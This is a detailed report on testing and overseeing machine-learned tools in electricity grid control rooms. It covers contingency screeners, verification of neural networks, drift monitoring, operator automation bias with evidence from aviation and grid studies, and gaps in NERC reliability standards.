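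The audit only limits the rate of missed dangers, though, and 15% is a very loose limit. On the invented grid, it would allow more than 700 dangerous contingencies among the 4,750 skipped. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 sampled power flows with no overload among them, under the statistical bound that Manoharan uses. The method also covers only overloads caused by too much current, not voltage problems like those in Spain.

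A small audit could still warn operators that the screener is skipping dangerous contingencies. If the software checks a random 250 of the 4,750 skipped contingencies, it has only a 10% chance of finding at least one of the two dangerous ones. If it draws a new sample every five minutes and the same two stay dangerous, that chance rises to 73% within an hour.

There are too many combinations of outages to list them all. *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (2026) fits a screening model to the intact grid and single outages, then uses it to pick a small set of multiple outages for full power flow calculations. It tests this method on standard IEEE test grids. The calculations confirm how severe the chosen combinations are, but the quality of the selection depends on whether single outages are a fair guide to multiple ones.

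### Proofs about neural networks

A test set shows how a neural network behaved on a finite number of cases. Formal verification tries to prove something about every input in a continuous range, for example that no pattern of demand between two limits will make the network propose an unsafe voltage.

A verifier starts with a range for each input and calculates a range covering every value that each later number in the network could take. If the final range stays within the safety limit, the proof is complete. The calculated range is often wider than the true one. For example, x − x is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only that x lies between 0 and 1 will get a range of −1 to 1. Splitting the inputs into smaller pieces narrows the range but multiplies the computation. *E-Globe* (2026) points out that the verification problem is NP-complete even for a common, simple type of network, so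 all known exact methods can become impossibly slow as the network grows.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, verified networks that estimate the cheapest acceptable way to run a grid from the demand at each bus. Their test grids had 57 to 793 buses. They trained some networks in the standard way and others with an added penalty for a bad proven worst case. For the networks that predict every voltage on the largest grid, the worst voltage violations were as follows, with 1.0 equal to the nominal voltage:

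| Training | Worst found in 5,000 test cases | Proven ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.01 | 53.0 |
| With the penalty | 0.05 | 0.35 |

A violation of 53 times the nominal voltage has no practical meaning and mainly shows that the verifier could not find a tighter ceiling. The true worst case for each network lies between the two columns. The penalty lowered the ceiling enormously, but 0.35 is still large. On a 400 kV grid, it would be 140 kV past a limit, when Spain's upper limit is only 35 kV above nominal. Giraud and colleagues accept that this may be too much for widespread use. They did prove that one network for the 57-bus grid could never overload a line. The penalty also reduced accuracy on the largest grid, where the average mismatch in active power at individual buses rose from 10.5% to 15.1%.

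The proofs cover demand between 60% and 100% of nominal, with every line in its usual place. They don't cover a storm that pushes demand to 105% or brings down a line. A utility could ask for a proof over a wider range, but the proven ceilings got worse as the range widened, and planning models of large interconnections have tens of thousands of buses. Verification also requires a mathematical definition of an error. For an optimisation tool, line limits supply that definition. No equation defines the right load forecast, so a verifier could prove only partial properties, such as that predicted demand never falls as a winter day gets colder.

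### Shadow running, drift and fallbacks

In shadow running, a new tool receives live data while operators keep using the old one, and engineers compare the two. This exposes problems that laboratory tests tend to miss, such as late data, mislabelled switches or an unexpected network layout. Shadow running puts the grid at no risk because nobody acts on the new tool's output.

But the trial may not include any bad weather. There were five dangerous cold spells in 11 years, so a one-winter trial has a little less than an even chance of including one. Engineers can replay old storms through the tool if developers kept those storms out of the training data. Success in one storm is also weak evidence. In the invented example, a screener that finds only 90% of dangerous contingencies would still find all 20 in about one of every eight storm runs.

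Recommendations are harder to test this way. If the new tool suggests one switching action and the operator takes another, engineers can't observe what the suggested action would have done and have to rely on a simulation.

Drift monitoring continues the comparison after the tool goes into use. A utility might track a forecast's average error over the past 30 days and raise an alarm if it passes 3%. This works for gradual changes, such as a growing number of electric heaters, but it works poorly for a storm because one very bad day barely moves a 30-day average.

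The usual fix for drift is to retrain the model or add recent data, and the Slovenian results suggest that some tools need this constantly. But a retrained model differs slightly from the one that was tested in shadow running. A utility that updates a model every week can't repeat a winter-long trial each time, so it needs a shorter fixed test, ideally one that includes past storms.

An alarm is useful only if operators have something to fall back on. For a forecast, the fallback could be an older model plus extra reserve. For a recommender, the software could hide the suggestions and leave operators to their usual studies. The alarm must also come early enough for operators to prepare. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe an AI assistant for grid operators that sends an alarm in advance when its confidence in an action is low, so that people are already following the situation when they have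 to take over. This works only if the confidence score is right in unfamiliar conditions, where such scores are least tested.

The obvious fallback for a screener is to run the full contingency list, but the control room may lack the computing power to do that in time. If its computers can complete 1,000 full power flows every five minutes, 5,000 contingencies take 25 minutes. That is just inside the 30 minutes allowed for a Real-time Assessment, but in a storm that is disconnecting lines and plants every few minutes, the results would be out of date before the run finished. A utility that names the full list as its fallback has to pay for enough computing power to run it quickly, and most of that capacity will sit idle on ordinary days.

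## Do operators rely too much on automated advice?

An alarm about unfamiliar weather, or a fallback for a failed tool, is only useful if an operator acts on it. The operator may have to question a recommendation that looks reasonable, or stop using a tool that has been right for months. Experiments in other fields show that people often fail to do this, but researchers have hardly studied the problem in grid control rooms. In one simulator study of a learned adviser, the participant had the opposite problem and often ignored the tool.

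### Over-reliance is several different problems

| Problem | Invented example in a control room |
|---|---|
| Commission error: following wrong advice | A tool recommends switching a line, and the operator does it although another screen shows that this will overload a transformer |
| Omission error: missing what the tool did not flag | An alarm filter hides a tripped line, and the operator does not look at the full list |
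| Loss of situational awareness | A tool has handled congestion all morning, and when it stops, the operator doesn't know which lines are near their limits |
| Skill decay | After two years of ready-made switching plans, an operator needs far longer to work one out alone |
| Disuse: ignoring good advice | After dozens of false alarms about unusual weather, an operator dismisses the correct one |

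Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which call for different remedies. Operators make commission errors when they follow bad advice, and omission errors when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. A reminder to double-check recommendations may prevent a commission error, but it doesn't help with an omission error, because there is no recommendation to check. FirstEnergy's operators made an omission error in 2003, when their alarm system failed and they took the lack of alarms to mean the grid was healthy.

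Some remedies for over-reliance can also cause disuse. An operator who has learned to distrust a tool will follow less of its bad advice, and probably less of its good advice too.

### What the early experiments found

Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA in the 1990s. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students on a simple flight simulator used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight short flights, 100 events called for a response, such as pressing a button when a gauge went into the red.

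Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses when the aid was right (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
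| Events missed when the aid was silent (6 events) | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed (6 events) | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses overall (100 events) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions. The same screen showed the correct information, which they knew was reliable.

The aid still improved their overall performance. With it, they responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 events it handled well and about 6 fewer of the other 12. But the aid would have done more harm than good if a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much damage as a mistake on one of the 88. A grid tool is most likely to be wrong in unusual conditions, which is also when a mistake is likely to do the most damage.

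The students underestimated the aid. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. So people can say they distrust a tool and still follow it, and a utility won't learn much about how its operators use a tool if it only asks how much they trust it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors.

Professional experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put airline pilots through simulated flights with similar automation failures, and some pilots later remembered seeing confirming information that had never been there. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. It also describes how operators of US Patriot missile batteries followed the automated system and shot down a British and an American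 aircraft during the 2003 Iraq War, killing three aircrew.

#### Losing track, and losing skill

Endsley and Kiris studied what happens when automation stops by giving people a navigation task with help from an expert system, software that applies written rules. When the system failed, people who had a poor grasp of the situation took longer to make decisions. People's grasp depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that it most likely suffered because people had shifted from actively working on a problem to passively watching a machine do it.

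A person can also lose track of what the automation is doing while it is working as designed. SA Technologies, a human-factors company, gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that made the plane descend at 3,300 feet per minute, which is much steeper.

SA Technologies treats loss of skill as a separate part of the same problem, but the evidence cited here for it is much weaker. The students in Skitka's study spent little more than an hour on their flights, far too little time to lose a skill. A convincing study would have to follow operators for months or years and test them regularly without the tool.

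*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments, found that people monitor automation poorly when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. Control room operators work under these conditions during a storm.

### What researchers have measured in grid control rooms

The closest grid experiment comes from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) tested ACAT, an early neural-network tool that recommends actions when contingency analysis predicts a problem. One participant worked through seven scenarios on a simulated 118-bus grid, with and without ACAT.

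The participant trusted the written procedures more than ACAT in most scenarios, and said that interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem without it. ACAT identified equipment by bus number, while operators know substations by name. It also recommended load shedding too often, and the participant solved every scenario without any. Operators are often right to ignore a tool with these problems.

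But some of ACAT's advice was useful. In one scenario of medium difficulty, the participant took 918 seconds with ACAT and 468 without, but needed much smaller changes to the grid, with a score for their size falling from 369 to 182. Familiarity explains some of the improvement, because the participant had already solved this scenario without ACAT. But the score on a later repeat without ACAT was 285, which suggests that ACAT did help. The participant's trust in ACAT remained low. Across all seven scenarios, the changes were larger with ACAT in four and smaller in three.

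The participant also made a mistake unrelated to trusting ACAT too much. In another scenario, the participant found a set of actions that cleared every violation in the study tool, but left one out on the simulated live console, wrongly confident that the remaining action would be enough. A rule that gives the operator the final decision relies on the operator being right in cases like this.

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of all eight senior operators at TenneT who used GridOptions, the tool that recommends switching actions. GridOptions may not be a learned model, but operators use it in much the same way as they would use one. All eight completed 11 small tasks, though some needed help, and gave the tool a moderate average trust score of 69 out of 100. Three of them then worked more freely with it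 and rated its usability at 92 and their workload at zero.

These results are good for the interface, but they provide almost no evidence about over-reliance, because the tool never gave poor advice during the test. The test also removed the competing tasks that make people monitor automation badly. Two of the three operators who rated usability and workload were included because they had done especially well in the first part. Viebahn, who led the study, is also one of the engineers who developed GridOptions.

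Operators sometimes skipped the last step, opening a substation diagram to see exactly what the tool's plan would switch, because they thought they already knew. They were probably right, and it saved time. But they could miss the one occasion when the plan differs from the usual one, so this deserves a follow-up.

In a newer study at TenneT, *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked operators to think aloud during two sessions in the control room. A day ahead, the operators had time to explore but faced uncertain forecasts, while close to real time they knew what the problem was but had little time to study it. Koster and colleagues used what they learned to design new ways of working with the tool, but did not measure how much operators relied on it.

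TenneT's studies are connected to AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, by September 2025 the project had defined 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios, and procedures for measuring operators' trust and workload. That report gives no results from tests with people. The project plans to release its software as open source, including an assistant connected to a simulated grid (AI4REALNET, 2026). Other researchers could then plant wrong advice in the simulator and test whether operators notice it.

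So far, the direct evidence on grid operators comes from one participant who used an immature tool and eight who used one that worked well. None of these studies measured how often operators follow wrong advice or miss something the tool left out.

### How far results from other fields carry over

Professionals in other fields have similar worries about over-reliance, but those worries don't show how often it happens. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak, Van Rooy and Saroukanoff, 2026) surveyed 66 people, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. The respondents looked at images of ships on possible collision courses, described what they would do, and then saw a simulated AI assistant's advice with a simple explanation.

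Most participants said they had not changed their minds, but they had little reason to, because their answers already broadly matched the correct ones and the assistant was never wrong. Several worried that junior officers would stop judging traffic for themselves. These participants know the job, and their account of how skills might fade is plausible, but Jirak and colleagues did not test anyone's skill over time.

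Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) lists reduced vigilance, deskilling and over-reliance among the risks of partly automated trains, in which the driver increasingly supervises. It draws on simulations, earlier research and expert opinion. Grid operators do very different work from train drivers, but they too may have to take over suddenly after a long quiet period.

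The aviation experiments are probably a reliable guide to which errors are possible, but not to how often grid operators make them. Skitka's students had seconds to respond while doing a continuous joystick task, and their careers were not at stake. Grid operators often have minutes, along with colleagues, written procedures and physics-based software that can test an action, all of which should help them catch errors.

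Operators' job is harder than the students' in other ways. The students could check the aid against gauges that were always right. No gauge shows what will happen if a line fails next, so an operator has to check one calculation against another, and both may use the same wrong data. The aid was also wrong on 12% of events, which gave students regular practice at noticing errors, while an operator may see a good tool fail only a few times a year.

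A doctor who doubts a program's reading of a scan can often order another test before acting. A grid operator can sometimes wait for more information too, but the grid may have changed by the time it arrives. Regulators therefore shouldn't use error rates from medical studies directly in reliability calculations for control rooms.

### When a human check adds little

A tool and an operator together can be much safer than either alone, provided they don't fail at the same time. Let p be the chance that a recommendation is wrong and c the chance that the operator catches a wrong one. Then:

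chance that a wrong recommendation gets through = p × (1 − c)

These invented rates show how a storm can affect both parts:

| | Ordinary day | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is wrong | 1% | 10% |
| Operator catches a wrong one | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong recommendation gets through | 0.1% | 5% |

The tool makes more errors in a storm because conditions are outside its training data, and the operator catches fewer of them because alarms, phone calls and equipment failures also need attention. If the tool is wrong 10 times as often and the operator misses 5 times as large a share of its errors, a recommendation is 50 times as likely to be wrong and go uncaught. Even if only 1% of the year's recommendations come during storms, they would account for about a third of the year's uncaught errors. A utility that measured both rates only in good weather would badly underestimate the risk during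 storms.

The students in Skitka's study caught only 35% of the wrong instructions, even with reliable gauges in front of them. A 50% catch rate for trained professionals may therefore be less pessimistic than it sounds, though nobody knows the rate for grid operators.

Adding a second operator may not help much. Suppose that 40% of the tool's errors in the storm come from a wrong switch position that also appears on every screen in the room. No operator can spot those errors by looking at the screens. The first operator catches five-sixths of the others, which gives the overall catch rate of 50%. If a second operator independently catches five-sixths of the visible errors that remain, the chance of a wrong recommendation getting through falls only from 5% to about 4.2%. A phone call to someone who can see the equipment could do more. If calls exposed half of the wrong switch positions, that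 chance would fall to 3% with only the first operator.

Even that small gain from a second person is uncertain. In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in either kind of error. The second student in each pair also had to solve arithmetic problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. Two grid operators on a busy shift might divide their attention similarly.

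Operators who check a tool's advice can also reject good recommendations. On an ordinary day, 990 of every 1,000 recommendations in the example are correct. If the operator wrongly rejects 5% of those, the check loses about 50 good recommendations while catching nine bad ones. This is usually tolerable because the operator's own solution may work just as well, or may only cost more, but it could be serious if the rejected advice was a warning. The check is most valuable when a wrong action could start a cascade and the operator has the time and independent information to recognise the mistake.

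### Which remedies work?

Reminding people to check automated advice has a poor record. Skitka told some students that they *could* verify the aid's instructions and others that they *must*, and this made no significant difference. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction didn't help either. A pop-up that asks an operator to confirm every recommendation would probably do no better, since it is easy to click without looking.

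Teaching people about automation bias worked somewhat better. Students who learned about the two kinds of error and how to prevent them followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those given ordinary training. That is a useful reduction for a short briefing, but they still followed more than 40% of the bad advice, and the briefing had no effect on omission errors.

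#### Explanations and confidence displays

An explanation helps if it gives the operator something to check. An operator can easily compare "Moving this line cuts the overload from 112% to 96%" with a power flow calculation. A fluent paragraph justifying the recommended action may only make the advice more persuasive. If the tool's data shows a switch in the wrong position, its explanation can be consistent with that error.

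The ACAT study suggests that more transparency alone would not have won the participant's trust, because some of the advice was poor and the labels were unfamiliar. The seafarers found their assistant's output easy to understand, but every explanation they saw supported a correct decision. GridOptions sensibly makes the operator choose between several options, but nobody has published a test of whether its users notice when all of them are bad.

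Confidence displays could direct an operator's limited attention to the recommendations most likely to be wrong. But if a tool misjudges a storm and shows 95% confidence in its recommendation, the display will steer the operator away from checking it. A fair trial of these displays therefore has to include wrong recommendations that the tool shows with high confidence.

#### Asking for the operator's view first

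Software can ask the operator for a judgement before showing its own. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes research on such "cognitive forcing functions", which aim to reduce over-reliance by making people think harder about a recommendation. This should also help with situational awareness, and could preserve skill, because the operator has to work on the problem actively.

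The maritime survey had participants answer before they saw the advice. It had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how well this order works. Answering first may also lead people to defend their answer against better advice.

This approach takes time. It is practical for a day-ahead switching plan, but it makes little sense for an operator with two minutes to relieve an overload or a reviewer with hundreds of outage requests. A utility could ask for the operator's view on a random sample of routine recommendations, perhaps one in 20. The answers would also give the utility a record of how well its staff solve problems unaided.

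For urgent work, Koster and colleagues propose that the operator specify the affected region and a time limit, and that the tool search for a solution within those bounds. For longer-term planning, the operator can set part of the plan and ask the tool to improve the rest. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that an AI assistant should sometimes require the human to reflect or contribute. These designs fit what Endsley and Kiris found about active involvement, but no one has tested how the designs affect errors in control rooms. They also can't protect against an outage that both the operator and the tool overlook.

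#### Practice with a tool that is wrong

The most promising remedy is probably to let operators practise with a tool that instructors have set up to make mistakes. This goes further than telling operators about automation bias, because they have to find the errors themselves while handling other work. Instructors can include bad recommendations, missing alarms and real warnings that look false. The exercise also needs some correct advice that looks odd, or operators could pass by rejecting everything.

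Practice of this kind would also measure how often operators catch bad advice, which nobody knows today, though a precise estimate would take many trials. An operator who catches 18 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The result would also be too optimistic if operators knew the exercise was about bad advice. Mixing a few planted errors into ordinary simulator sessions would make the measurement more realistic. Planting errors on the live grid would be reckless unless the software could reliably block the resulting action before it reached any equipment.

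Regular sessions without the tool serve a different purpose, which is to maintain the skills operators would need if it failed. It is unclear how often operators need these sessions, and whoever sets training requirements will have to decide with little evidence.

### Who gets the blame?

A serious objection to relying on operators' vigilance is that a utility could buy a poorly tested tool, tell its staff to verify every output, and blame any accident on an individual's failure to follow instructions. The operator would be held responsible without having chosen the tool, seen its test results or had enough time to check its outputs. At CAISO, for example, outage reviewers have about three and a half minutes per new request, which isn't long enough to repeat the analysis.

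The experiments support much of this objection. Telling students that they must verify the aid did not significantly reduce their errors. Mosier and colleagues also told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. A rule that only demands vigilance may therefore change who gets the blame without making accidents less likely. Ji argues more generally that a system can shift attention, confidence and responsibility even when a person formally makes the final decision.

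There is still a case for giving operators some responsibility for what they do with a tool. In the same study, pilots who personally felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only after the experiment and didn't create it, so careful pilots may just feel more accountable. Skitka's students did worse when they felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility.

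It would be fairer to hold operators responsible only for checks they have the time, information and practice to carry out, and to hold the utility responsible for everything else. If reviewers find after an incident that an operator accepted bad advice, they should ask how many other operators would have done the same with the same screens and workload. The utility can test this by running the case in its simulator with several other operators. If most of them also accept the advice, disciplining the first operator won't fix the problem.

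## Do existing reliability standards already cover learned tools?

A regulator can penalise a utility for using a badly tested tool only if the utility has broken a rule. The main standards for control-room analysis don't mention learned models, but they rarely name any kind of software. They could still cover learned models if the duties they impose apply to the ways these models fail.

We can test the existing standards on the invented grid with 5,000 possible contingencies. Its transmission operator can run 1,000 full power flows every five minutes and uses a learned screener to pick 250 contingencies for the physics-based software. Staff on shift see only those 250 results, which the company treats as its Real-time Assessment. During an ice storm unlike anything in its training data, the screener leaves out two dangerous contingencies.

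Each standard consists of numbered requirements (R1, R2 and so on) and matching measures, which list evidence that would show compliance. Auditors from the regional entities work mainly from these, but NERC's *DRAFT Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet* for TOP-001 reserves their right to ask for more.

### The duty to assess the grid every 30 minutes

NERC's *TOP-001-6* requires each transmission operator to ensure that a Real-time Assessment takes place at least once every 30 minutes (R13). IRO-008 puts the same duty on reliability coordinators. These duties apply to few companies; FERC counted 170 transmission operators and 12 reliability coordinators in its *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026).

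NERC's definition of the assessment lists inputs it must reflect, including load, outages and equipment ratings, but doesn't prescribe a method. A company may therefore use a learned screener, and an auditor may ask whether the result reflects those inputs. Suppose developers trained the screener with a fixed rating of 1,100 MW for a line, and the company cuts the rating to 1,000 MW on a hot day. The screener will still score contingencies against the old rating, and the physics-based software will apply the new one only to those the screener passes on. An auditor could fairly object that the assessment doesn't fully reflect the line's current rating.

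It is harder to decide whether the company has assessed the 4,750 contingencies it dropped, because the standard's wording supports either answer. Under R25, the company has to use its reliability coordinator's methodology to determine when the grid exceeds a limit, and NERC includes "contingency sets" in the evidence for this. If the methodology calls for every single outage, a strict auditor could conclude that the company assessed only 250 of the 5,000. The company would reply that the screener evaluated all 5,000 and the physics-based software studied the worst. Conventional software often makes a first pass with an approximate formula too, which gives the company a decent precedent.

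The company could avoid the argument by using its spare computing power. Each run has room for 750 more power flows, so the software could work through the 4,750 skipped contingencies in seven runs, or 35 minutes. With about 4% more capacity, it would finish within 30 minutes. The software would then study every contingency, though some results would be nearly half an hour old.

Without such an arrangement, the storm case could easily pass an audit of R13. NERC suggests using a computer log of when each assessment ran as evidence, and the log would show a run every five minutes. R14 requires the company to act on any exceedance "identified as part of its Real-time monitoring or Real-time Assessment". Nobody identified the two dangerous contingencies, so R14 didn't require anyone to act on them. The company also has a general duty under R1 to maintain the reliability of its area. An enforcement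 lawyer could argue that relying on an untested screener breached that duty, but R1 doesn't define how good a tool must be.

TOP-001 deals better with tools that stop working. R9 requires companies to tell their reliability coordinator when their "monitoring and assessment capabilities" have an unplanned outage of 30 minutes or more. This clearly covers a crashed screener that leaves the company unable to assess the grid, but it may not cover a screener that keeps producing scores outside its validated range.

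R16 requires companies to give their system operators authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of the same capabilities. An operator can therefore refuse to let engineers take the screener down on a stormy afternoon to install a retrained version. R16 is less clear about whether that authority applies when a vendor swaps the model without downtime.

### Data, analysis and alarms

After the 2003 and 2011 blackouts, NERC wrote two standards about the tools themselves. TOP-010-1(i) covers transmission operators and balancing authorities, and IRO-018-1(i) covers reliability coordinators. *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval* (2016) linked both standards to the poor situational awareness that investigators had found in those blackouts.

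Companies need a procedure with criteria for judging the quality of their real-time data, a way to show that quality to system operators, and actions to take when the data are bad. An auditor could ask how the transmission operator in the example detects a stale reading or a wrong switch position before it reaches the screener. But readings from an ice storm can be accurate and still be unlike the training data, so a company could fully meet this requirement and have no protection against distribution shift.

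The current standards constrain a learned screener most strongly through a parallel requirement that each company have a procedure to "address the quality of analysis used in its Real-time Assessments". This procedure too must include criteria, a way to indicate quality, and actions to address problems. Because the screener decides what the assessment contains, it's hard to see how a company could claim that the requirement doesn't apply. An auditor could ask for the written criteria, the display or alert that shows whether the screener meets them, and logs showing that staff followed the procedure.

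The auditor could not insist on a particular criterion or a minimum detection rate, because each company sets its own. For reliability coordinators, NERC grades the severity of a violation by how many of the three elements are missing from the procedure, or by whether the company implemented a procedure at all. The grade doesn't depend on the quality of the criteria. The drafters also softened the duty to act. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2016) records that they replaced "resolve" with "address" after the industry commented on the draft.

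Reliability coordinators have to keep evidence about the quality of analysis for only a rolling 30 days, unless an enforcement authority tells them to hold it longer for an investigation. They have to keep most evidence about data quality for the current and previous calendar years. An auditor who arrives in March may therefore find no direct record of how a screener performed in a December storm, though the auditor can ask for other evidence.

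The rule on alarms comes directly from FirstEnergy's experience in 2003. NERC's *TOP-010-1* requires companies to have a monitor that notifies system operators of "a failure of its Real-time monitoring alarm processor". The screener isn't an alarm processor, but a learned alarm filter might well be part of one, and the monitor would then have to report a crash. If the filter is running but ranks a tripped line near the bottom of the list, a company could plausibly say that nothing has failed.

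### Measuring quality when a model always answers

NERC's *Real-time Assessment Quality of Analysis* (2019) gives examples of criteria that companies can use. For a state estimator, these include the number of iterations (repeated calculations that approach an answer), failure to converge on an answer, and a performance index. For contingency analysis, they include the time since the last solution and the number of contingencies the software could not solve. NERC and the regional entities endorsed this guidance, so their compliance staff give deference to its examples, though the final decision depends on the facts of each case.

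These indicators suit physics-based software because it has equations to satisfy. A state estimator's performance index is usually the weighted sum of squares that it minimises:

J = sum over all readings of [(reading − value from the circuit equations) ÷ typical meter error]²

The difference inside the brackets is called a residual. If the network model is right and the meters have only their usual random errors, J should be close to the number of readings minus the number of unknown voltages and angles. With 3,000 readings and 1,000 unknowns, J averages about 2,000, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 2,000), or about 63. If a wrong switch position pushes J to 2,600, more than nine standard deviations above the average, staff know that something is wrong even if they don't yet know what. NERC suggests a warning above two standard deviations and a severe one above three.

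A residual exists because the circuit equations relate 3,000 readings to only 1,000 unknowns. The screener produces 5,000 scores that don't have to satisfy any equation, and there is nothing to compare them with. It also doesn't iterate, so it can't fail to converge.

In the storm, all the usual indicators would look healthy. The servers would be running, the inputs would be fresh, and the physics-based software would have solved 250 contingencies out of 250. The screener's mistakes could even improve these figures, because a power flow often fails to solve for the most severe contingencies, which may leave the grid with no workable state. If the screener wrongly dropped three of these, the number unsolved would fall from three to zero.

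A home-made screener would probably fall under the guidance's category for in-house applications. For these, the guidance suggests checking that the servers work, that the data arrive, and that any transfer limit from the tool matches the operating guidelines. A similar server check misled FirstEnergy's IT staff in 2003. Comparing a limit with the guidelines is a better check because it tests an output against something independent, but a ranking of contingencies has no such published reference. For stability tools, the guidance also suggests checking whether the underlying model covers enough of the grid to simulate the necessary contingencies, which is the closest it comes to a validated range.

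A company could build equivalents for a learned screener from methods that already exist:

| Indicator for physics-based tools | What it reveals | Equivalent for a learned screener |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to converge | The tool has no valid answer | An alarm for grid states unlike the training data |
| Large residuals | The answer conflicts with measurements | Full power flows on a random sample of dropped contingencies |
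| Unsolved contingencies | Gaps in the assessment | The number of contingencies with no full calculation in the past 30 minutes |
| Time since the last solution | Stale results | The same, plus the time since engineers last tested the current version on past storms |
| Quality and age of inputs | Bad data | The same |

The random sample is probably the most valuable, though the alarm for unfamiliar states is cheaper. Companies can adopt all five now, since NERC states that its lists aren't exhaustive and recommends using several criteria at once. But none is required, and a company that applied only the 2019 examples to its screener could expect regulators to be sympathetic.

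A company can add a good indicator and still not show it to the operators on shift. The standards require companies to show system operators the quality of their data, but NERC's guidance confirms that this requirement doesn't cover the quality of analysis, because support engineers sometimes monitor that instead. An engineer at home could get an email saying that the screener has left its validated range while the operator's screen still looks normal.

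Regulators have asked better questions than the standards require. FERC, NERC and regional entities visited nine control rooms to study how companies carry out the assessment. *Real-time Assessments* (Calhoun and Thiry, 2021) then listed points for companies to consider, including when they should stop relying on the state estimator and how they know that their reliability coordinator "is running all of the contingencies". Asking the company in the example either question would quickly draw attention to the screener, but neither question is enforceable.

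Calhoun and Thiry also urged companies to set criteria for switching to an alternate assessment, for instance after 10 or 15 minutes, and to practise it. NERC's *TOP-001-3 R13 and IRO-008-2 R4 Real Time Assessments* gives examples of how to complete an assessment without contingency analysis, or without any EMS. Companies therefore have a reasonable amount of advice on fallbacks for a lost tool, but they would have to decide for themselves when a tool that is still running counts as lost.

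### Forecasts, emergencies and cold weather

The data standards, TOP-003 and IRO-010, let companies demand the data they need from others. NERC's *TOP-003-6* (2023), an earlier version, requires each transmission operator to document the "data and information necessary" for its next-day studies, real-time monitoring and Real-time Assessments. In February 2026, FERC approved successors to TOP-003-7 and IRO-010-5, the versions then in force. The successors mainly add data on inverter-based resources, such as solar farms, wind farms and batteries, which connect to the grid through power electronics.

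These standards clearly cover the screener's live inputs, including data from a neighbour's grid of the kind that was missing in 2011. It's less certain that they cover ten years of records for training, because a neighbour could argue that today's assessment doesn't need old data. Without a new standard, a reliability coordinator might also use its specification to ask which transmission operators screen contingencies with a learned model, and under what conditions they have tested it. An auditor can check that a specification exists and that companies answered it, but can't use it to judge whether the training data included enough bad weather.

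The emergency standard, EOP-011, requires transmission operators and balancing authorities to have plans, including for load shedding, that govern what they do once they recognise an emergency. The cold-weather standard, EOP-012, requires power plant owners to calculate an extreme cold temperature for each site from local records and prepare their equipment for it. Balancing authorities have no matching duty to know the coldest day in their forecasting models' training data. FERC approved a revised version of EOP-012 that took effect in October 2025 and ordered NERC to report every two years, from October 2026 to October 2034, on whether the standard is adequate.

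Existing standards leave a gap for forecasts. The requirement on quality of analysis applies to Real-time Assessments, which happen long after companies use a day-ahead load forecast. TOP-002, the standard for next-day planning, requires balancing authorities to plan for expected demand and reserves, and to have a method for producing a five-day hourly forecast in extreme cold. An auditor could ask to see the method, but TOP-002 doesn't limit the forecast error or require a company to test the method on past storms. PJM's large forecast error during Winter Storm Elliott would not in itself have broken any of these rules.

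### What happens when someone retrains the model?

The cybersecurity standards have the most detailed rules on changing software, so they seem the natural place to regulate retraining. They cover systems that could affect the grid within about 15 minutes if they failed or someone misused them. They would normally cover a screener inside the EMS, but may not cover a server that forecasts the next day's load.

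CIP-010-4, the version that applies to most companies, requires a baseline record of each important system's operating system, installed software and versions, open network ports and security patches. Staff must authorise any change that departs from the baseline, including a retrained screener that a vendor delivers as a new software version. If an update changes only a file of fitted numbers, the company could argue that the system still matches its baseline, even though the screener now ranks contingencies differently.

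Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* raises this concern about vendors' model updates in general, which can change what an operator sees without going through the utility's change process. Ampyx sells services to utilities, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but the standard's wording supports the point.

The next version may leave a wider gap. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 revised cybersecurity standards, which replace the fixed baseline with an approach better suited to software that moves between machines. They become mandatory in 2028, but companies can adopt them early on set dates. The first of these dates was in late November 2026, six months after the order's effective date, as given in Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

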